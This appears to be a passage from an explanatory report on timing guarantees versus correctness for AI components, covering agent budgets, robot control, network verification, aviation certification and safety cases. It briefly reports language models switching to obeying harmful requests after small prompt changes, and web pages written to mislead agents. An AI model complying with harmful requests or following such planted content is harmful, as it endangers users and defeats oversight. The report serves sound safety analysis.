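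The system can prevent the overshoot by refusing to start any call that could exceed the remaining budget. *Token Budgets* (2026), which also catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets, tested this with a spending limit too low for even one call. Its software and Ye and Tan's each refused all 30 calls.

The same rule can enforce a deadline. Suppose the invented agent must stop within 120 seconds. One step can take up to 101 seconds, so no step may start after 19 seconds. At the typical 9 seconds per step, the agent can start only three. Tighter limits on each step let the agent use much more of the available time. If the engineers reduce the limits to 500 tokens per call and 10 seconds per tool, a step takes at most 21 seconds, and the agent may start new steps until 99 seconds have passed, which is enough for the typical run of 72 seconds.

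Ye and Tan also require that the budgets an agent gives its subagents add up to no more than its own. This rule suits tokens and money, but time works differently. Two subagents running in parallel can use the same minute, though both must finish early enough for their parent to combine the results.

In a test on 70 programming problems, contracts reduced token use by 90 per cent. The agents solved 52.9 per cent of the problems with contracts and 60.0 per cent without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Time limits had a clearer drawback. On 50 logic puzzles, a quick mode with a 30-second limit timed out in 26 per cent of cases, and a slower mode with a 90-second limit in 10 per cent. Ye and Tan report an average time of 6.9 seconds for the quick mode. This can't count the timed-out runs at their full 30 seconds, because they alone would bring the average to 7.8. The average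 on its own therefore makes the 30-second limit look more generous than it was.

### Deadlines on shared servers

Budgets limit what an agent does, but not how long it waits behind other people's requests. Companies that run language models usually set a target for how quickly a certain share of requests should finish, and researchers design schedulers to meet such targets.

Some of these targets give longer answers more time. *VelServe* (2026) uses a deadline that depends on the number of tokens $n$ in the answer:

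$$D + (n - 1)S,$$

where $D$ is the time allowed for the first token and $S$ the time allowed for each later one. With 1 second for the first token and 0.15 for each later one, an answer of 300 tokens is due after 46 seconds and one of 2,000 after 301. On one model, the system could handle 1.29 requests a second under this kind of target, while the best of five other schedulers managed 0.46.

*HexAGenT* (2026) sets the deadline for an agent's whole run as a multiple of the time the run takes when nothing else is using the server. It then measures the tightest deadline that 95 or 99 per cent of runs still meet. These are reasonable targets for a company whose customers don't want to wait, but a run that takes longer on its own gets a later deadline. The computer that keeps an unstable aircraft under control gets no extra time for a longer answer. And if 1 run in 100 may be late, an agent that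 makes one decision a minute can be late once every 100 minutes on average.

A scheduler may also deliberately use up spare time. *PackServe* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) predicts how much requests will slow one another and packs them onto fewer machines, as long as they should still meet their targets. This saves hardware but leaves less spare time if a prediction is wrong.

*Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) considers a fixed deadline. In its example, four blocks of evidence arrive at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, a question about them may not arrive until 4 seconds, and the answer is due at 4.5 seconds. If the program waits for the question, it needs 0.25 seconds per block and finishes at 5 seconds, which is too late. It can instead spend 0.75 seconds on each block as it arrives, building an index that can answer any possible question. This takes three times as much computing but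 meets the deadline. Such a calculation requires known running times, which a language model on a shared server doesn't have.

### Acting while the model is still computing

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that developers usually train agents in environments that don't change while the model reasons. This is realistic for most programming but not for driving. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) combines one part that reacts after limited reasoning with another that plans for longer, much like the separation in CIRCA. In tests, the combination did better on average than either part alone as the time pressure grew.

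*Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) describes a program in which a language model advises a driver. The researchers ran each model 300 times and set its deadline to the longest time they observed, which was 250 milliseconds for a medium-sized model. If the conditions stay the same and the times are independent, the next run has about a 1 in 300 chance of missing the deadline. A system that requested advice every second would then miss a deadline about once every five minutes. The program has a handler for late answers, so it uses the observed maximum only as a budget.

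The same problem arises in robots controlled by *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. If the robot waited for the model before every command, the model would have to answer within one control step, which *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls "practically unattainable". The model therefore produces a *chunk* of many future actions at once. In simple versions, the robot carries out part of the chunk and then stands still until the next one is ready. In newer versions, it keeps carrying out the current chunk while the model computes the next.

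*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) measures the delay in control steps. If the model takes a time $\delta$ and the robot needs a command every $\Delta t$, the delay is

$$d = \left\lfloor \frac{\delta}{\Delta t} \right\rfloor.$$

*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports that its model takes 80 ms on a fast graphics card. With a command every 20 ms, the computation lasts $d = 4$ steps, so the model must start on the next chunk at least four steps before the current one runs out. In general, the robot always has a next command if the remaining actions last at least as long as the model's computation.

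The 80 ms is a measured time, so it guarantees that the model will finish before the robot runs out of commands only if it is also an upper bound. If the model starts when 25 actions are left, the robot has 500 ms of commands, and an 80 ms computation leaves a large margin. But if the model runs on a remote server and a network delay raises the time to 600 ms, the robot runs out of commands and needs a fallback, such as holding its position. *Pixel* (2026) describes a robot with a separate loop that supplies commands while the model computes. Engineers could bound the execution time of a small loop like this and schedule it with ordinary real-time methods.

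*FASTER* (2026) points out, about earlier work on smooth motion, that sending a robot commands at regular intervals doesn't ensure that it reacts quickly. If the robot takes a picture for the model every 500 ms and the model needs 80 ms to process it, a cup that falls just after one picture won't affect the robot's movements until 580 ms later. Until then, every command arrives on time but is based on a picture taken before the cup fell.

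The new actions can also be slightly out of date when the robot starts using them, because the model chose them for the position the robot was in when it took the picture. *FutureRTC* (2026) describes how this mismatch can make the robot jerk between chunks. *VLASH* (2025) reduces the mismatch by adding the movements the robot will make in the meantime to its current position, so the model plans from where the robot will be. This works for the robot's own arm because the system already knows its next commands, but it doesn't predict where somebody else will have moved the cup.

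## Does a guarantee about time say anything about whether a learned component acts correctly?

A timing guarantee rules out late answers but gives almost no information about whether the answers are right. A robot arm can receive every command on time and still close its hand where the cup used to be. For a neural network, the timing bound usually doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would make the network's output useless but leave its timing bound unchanged.

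Engineers therefore need a separate argument for correctness, and several things that make running times easy to guarantee are missing from it.

### Why running times are easier to guarantee

To check timing, engineers only have to compare two numbers, the running time and the deadline. The right answer from a collision-avoidance program depends on the encounter, so to show that the program is correct, they have to compare its answers with a rule across all the encounters it could meet.

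Engineers often can't write a rule that defines when a learned component acts correctly. The X-29's deadline came from the physics of the aircraft, but engineers train a network to find pedestrians in camera images because they can't define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that the intended behaviour of such a component comes from its training data instead of written requirements. The usual measures of test coverage don't help either, because every neuron takes some part in every run, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage.

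Overestimating a running time errs on the safe side, though it wastes some hardware. When a component must choose between two answers, often neither is safe in every case. For example, turning left avoids a collision in one encounter and causes one in another. Even giving a warning whenever there is doubt has drawbacks. According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the older collision-avoidance system TCAS II often raises false alarms, which add to the pilots' workload.

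Timing bounds also combine more easily than accuracy figures. Response-time analysis needs only each task's timing bound, how often the task runs and how long it holds any locks. For accuracy, suppose a robot's camera network finds the obstacles correctly in 99 per cent of images, and its planner chooses a safe route for 99 per cent of correct obstacle maps. If each image were an independent sample, at least 98 per cent of the routes would be safe. But the robot's movements determine what its camera sees next. If the network misses a glass door, the robot drives closer and the network may keep missing it, so the 98 per cent figure no longer applies.

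### New inputs and retrained networks

The timing bound of a fixed network covers every input, including images that nobody thought of during development, but the accuracy measured in tests applies only to inputs like those tested. A network trained on dry runways takes no longer to process an image of a snow-covered one, so its timing doesn't show that the answer is less reliable.

Language models can be sensitive to much smaller changes. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites an experiment in which leading models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests in 5 to 20 per cent of cases after minor changes to the form of the prompt. A model that passes a safety test could therefore fail it if the form of the questions changed slightly.

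One precaution is to monitor the inputs while the system runs. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), from a joint project of EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, describes it as essential to check that inputs come from the distribution the developers planned for. The monitor needs its own timing bound, and it can miss an unusual input.

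After a network is retrained, its old timing bound normally still holds if the layers, number format and memory layout are the same. But the old accuracy tests were run on different weights, so their results may not apply to the new network. Programmers can often show that an edit to ordinary code affects only one function. Retraining can change every weight at once, so the network may get some inputs wrong that it used to get right, even if its average accuracy improves. If a component keeps learning in service, its behaviour can change after every update.

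### Proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

Some learned components have an exact rule to follow. The designers of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, described encounters with a *Markov decision process*, a model of how likely each outcome is after each possible action. They used it to score every possible instruction in every listed situation. The resulting table fills hundreds of gigabytes. Christensen and colleagues report that even a table for the horizontal part, reduced by a factor of about 180, takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to imitate the table.

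In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program that proved ten properties of early versions of these networks. One property was that a network always advises a strong right turn when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

Such a proof has to cover infinitely many inputs. It is possible because each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum and either passes it on or, if it is negative, outputs zero. If we know which neurons output zero, the whole network becomes a linear formula, which standard methods can analyse. But a network with 300 neurons has $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$, so a practical tool has to rule out large groups of them at once.

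A tiny network shows how this works. Its input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and it computes

$$a = \max(0, x), \qquad b = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = a + b.$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. A simple range analysis finds that $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 1, so it can show only that $y$ is at most 2. If we split the problem into positive and negative inputs, either $a$ or $b$ is zero in each case, so $y$ is at most 1 and the property holds.

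The range analysis overestimated because it added two maximum values that never occur together, just as a timing analysis may add the execution times of two slow pieces of code that never run together. This kind of error is safe because the analysis can fail to prove a true property but can't prove a false one. Network verification can therefore be sound in the same sense as timing analysis, once somebody has stated the property to prove.

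Exact verification is hard to scale because, in the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the size of the network. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. Their own method for calculating exactly how often a network violates a property took hours on 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks and hit a 24-hour time limit on slightly larger ones. The limit also depends on the property, because it is easier to show that small changes to one image don't affect its label than to prove something about every possible image. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of verification tools for aircraft collision avoidance, which found none that could both settle every question and handle large networks.

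Even a successful proof may cover little of what the network does. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still differ from the original table in many other encounters.

### Storing the network's mistakes in a table

A *Safety Net* is meant to guarantee agreement with the whole table. It combines a neural network with a smaller table that contains the right answer for every input the network gets wrong. The program looks in the smaller table first and uses the network only if the input isn't there.

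Damour, De Grancey and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021. They divided part of the horizontal problem into 304,000 boxes, each containing a range of inputs, and used verification tools to check whether the network agreed with the original table throughout each box. Where the tools couldn't confirm agreement, the program used the table instead. The checks covered every input within the boxes, including those between the table's entries, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

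Christensen and colleagues instead checked every listed input one by one for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. HCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five possible previous instructions.

| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Listed inputs per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
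| Inputs the networks got right alone, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored in total, roughly | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Combined size | 5 megabytes | 234 megabytes |
| Mean running time on a desktop processor | 20.2 microseconds | 46.4 microseconds |

With the corrections, both systems give the original table's answer for every listed input. This doesn't depend on how well the networks learned, because a worse network only needs a larger table of corrections. The guarantee from the safety layer around the learned scheduler also didn't depend on how well the scheduler had learned.

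The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same data, which is sensible here because the list contains every input the networks will ever receive. Without a complete list, this would normally be a mistake. Listing every input is possible only because a few numbers describe an encounter. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has about $10^{120}$ possible versions, far too many to list.

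Real encounters also fall between the listed inputs, and the program then uses the nearest one. HCAS lists 41 relative headings for a full circle. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so the heading the program uses may be off by up to 4.5 degrees. The original systems interpolated between entries instead, so a Safety Net can match every entry and still behave differently between them. The original table could also be wrong. If its designers assumed that pilots respond faster than they do, the Safety Net would reproduce that mistake.

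The table above gives mean running times, which Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation with a much faster processor than an aircraft is likely to carry. The system needs only one answer a second, so the margin is very large, but a certifier would still want a worst-case bound for the aircraft's own computer.

That bound should be achievable. Each network does a fixed amount of work, and an average VCAS network has about 90,000 corrections. If these were stored in a sorted list, a program could look up a correction, or determine that there is none, in at most 17 steps. A small learned component like this could therefore have both a sound timing bound and a proof that it gives the specified answers, although each would need its own evidence.

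It is less clear how far the method extends, even for collision avoidance. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would require listing about 1.2 billion inputs for each part of the problem, more than 20,000 times as many as HCAS.

### Certifying a network from samples

Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate for networks that are too large to verify or whose weights are secret. A regulator sets an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and the variations the system must withstand, such as glare or scratches on a camera lens. The developer then estimates the failure rate by running the network, without looking inside it.

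The method, called RoMA, makes many random variations of one input and, for each variation, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either as they are or after a mathematical transformation, a standard formula gives the probability that a wrong answer's confidence will cross a chosen threshold. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs of one kind, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

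On the small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes. This is encouraging for failure rates of a few per cent, but Levy and Perl also propose using the method for the aviation target of $10^{-9}$ per hour. On a normal curve, a score that is exceeded with a probability of $10^{-9}$ lies six standard deviations above the mean, where there are hardly any measurements. As in probabilistic timing analysis, the estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If very high scores are slightly more common than on a normal curve, the true failure rate could be far higher than the estimate.

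The margin for sampling error is also hard to reduce that far. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of samples needed to keep the error in an average below $t$, except with probability $\alpha$. For scores between 0 and 1, this is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}.$$

Keeping the error to at most 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence requires about 23,000 samples. Keeping it to at most $10^{-9}$ with the same confidence requires about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$, which would take about 73,000 years at a million samples a second. Levy and Perl illustrate their procedure with an emergency braking system and a target of $10^{-9}$, but leave certifying a real system to future work.

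When researchers added random typing errors to text for language models, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution. One estimate was still close, at 94.44 per cent against a true value of 94.61, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. Levy and Perl suggest choosing a similar set of variations that does pass, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. The resulting certificate would be valid for word substitutions but would not cover the typing errors that users make.

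The certificate also excludes deliberate attacks and any input outside the agreed variations. These exclusions may be acceptable for a braking camera, but they are much more serious for an agent that reads web pages, because anyone can write a page meant to mislead it. A material update to the system also requires a new certificate.

### What aviation regulators ask of learned components

Aviation authorities are still writing their rules for machine learning. EASA (2026) classifies systems by the role people play. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work with people under their oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human involvement in real time.

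EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they include systems trained with or without labelled examples. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

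EASA also publishes a concept paper that gives guidance before formal rules exist. In June 2026, EASA announced a new draft that adds Level 3, as well as symbolic AI (systems based on explicit rules and logic) and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). The comment period ended on 12 August. Developers can finish reinforcement learning before a system enters service, so covering it doesn't necessarily mean allowing an aircraft to learn in flight.

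A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is preparing ARP6983/ED-324, intended as a common standard for machine learning, as DO-178C is for software. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* had listed the end of that year. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still called it forthcoming. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only software levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

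The FAA has started with individual projects instead of a general standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is level D software, and the pilot makes the decision. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and its first approvals will be for fixed models. EASA will at first accept only supervised learning that takes place before the system enters service, and no learned components at levels A or B. For now, that rules out a neural network as the level A controller of an aircraft like the X-29.

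These restrictions make the timing question fairly conventional. Cima and colleagues include execution time, memory and stack use among the things to verify once a network is on the aircraft's computer. Developers must also show that the network keeps its accuracy when it is moved from the computers that trained it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that DO-178C will apply unchanged to the software that runs the network. If the hardware changes, EASA expects the developer to work out which evidence needs renewing.

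Correctness is much less settled. EASA asks developers for a numerical limit on how much worse a network might perform on new inputs. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA acknowledges that the theoretical limits are usually too loose for large networks. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulators have not yet issued guidelines on which tools and methods to use for such objectives.

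The FAA also worries that ARP6983/ED-324 focuses on how developers build a network rather than on evaluating the finished one. The agency wants evidence about the deployed model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar complaint about ordinary software.

### The dispute over guarantees for general AI systems

A collision-avoidance network has a narrow job, so engineers can at least state what it should do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a way to give guarantees for much more general systems. Its co-authors include Stuart Russell, who helped develop the theory of bounded optimality, and Clark Barrett, who worked on the ACAS Xu proofs.

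Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification in that world model. The verifier should produce a proof that others can check, or at least a limit on the probability of harm.

Timing analysis has the same structure, with a machine model, a deadline and a method for calculating the bound. A Safety Net is also a small example. Its Markov decision process is the world model, the table that process produces is the specification, and the check of every listed input is the verification.

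Critics doubt that this can work outside such narrow problems. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof about an AI system's effects applies only to a model of the world, and that nobody can model people, biology or society accurately enough for the proof to mean much. He adds that predictions would require detailed data about the current state of the world, which is rarely available.

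Dalrymple and colleagues accept that any guarantee is relative to the world model. One way to allow for ignorance is to include every outcome that might plausibly follow from an action, much as timing analysts include every state the processor might be in. But real-time engineers will recognise that such a model can be too pessimistic to be useful. If it includes serious harm as a possible result of almost any email, the verifier can't approve an agent that sends email. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a world model can be broad enough to be sound and still precise enough to permit useful work. The collision-avoidance results show that this is possible when a few numbers describe the situation, but they provide little evidence about an agent that deals with people.

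A less demanding approach is to ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before training runs for the most capable models continue. A safety case can combine proofs, test results and expert judgement, so it doesn't require a formal model of the world. A reviewer can accept a proof that a cutoff always works in time and still reject the claim that the model won't cause harm before the cutoff.

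A safety case for a training run must also account for the model changing with every update, so test results from Monday may not apply on Friday. The restrictions around the model, such as which networks it can reach and who can stop it, can stay the same throughout the run. Evidence about these restrictions can therefore remain valid for longer, provided they still hold as the model becomes more capable.
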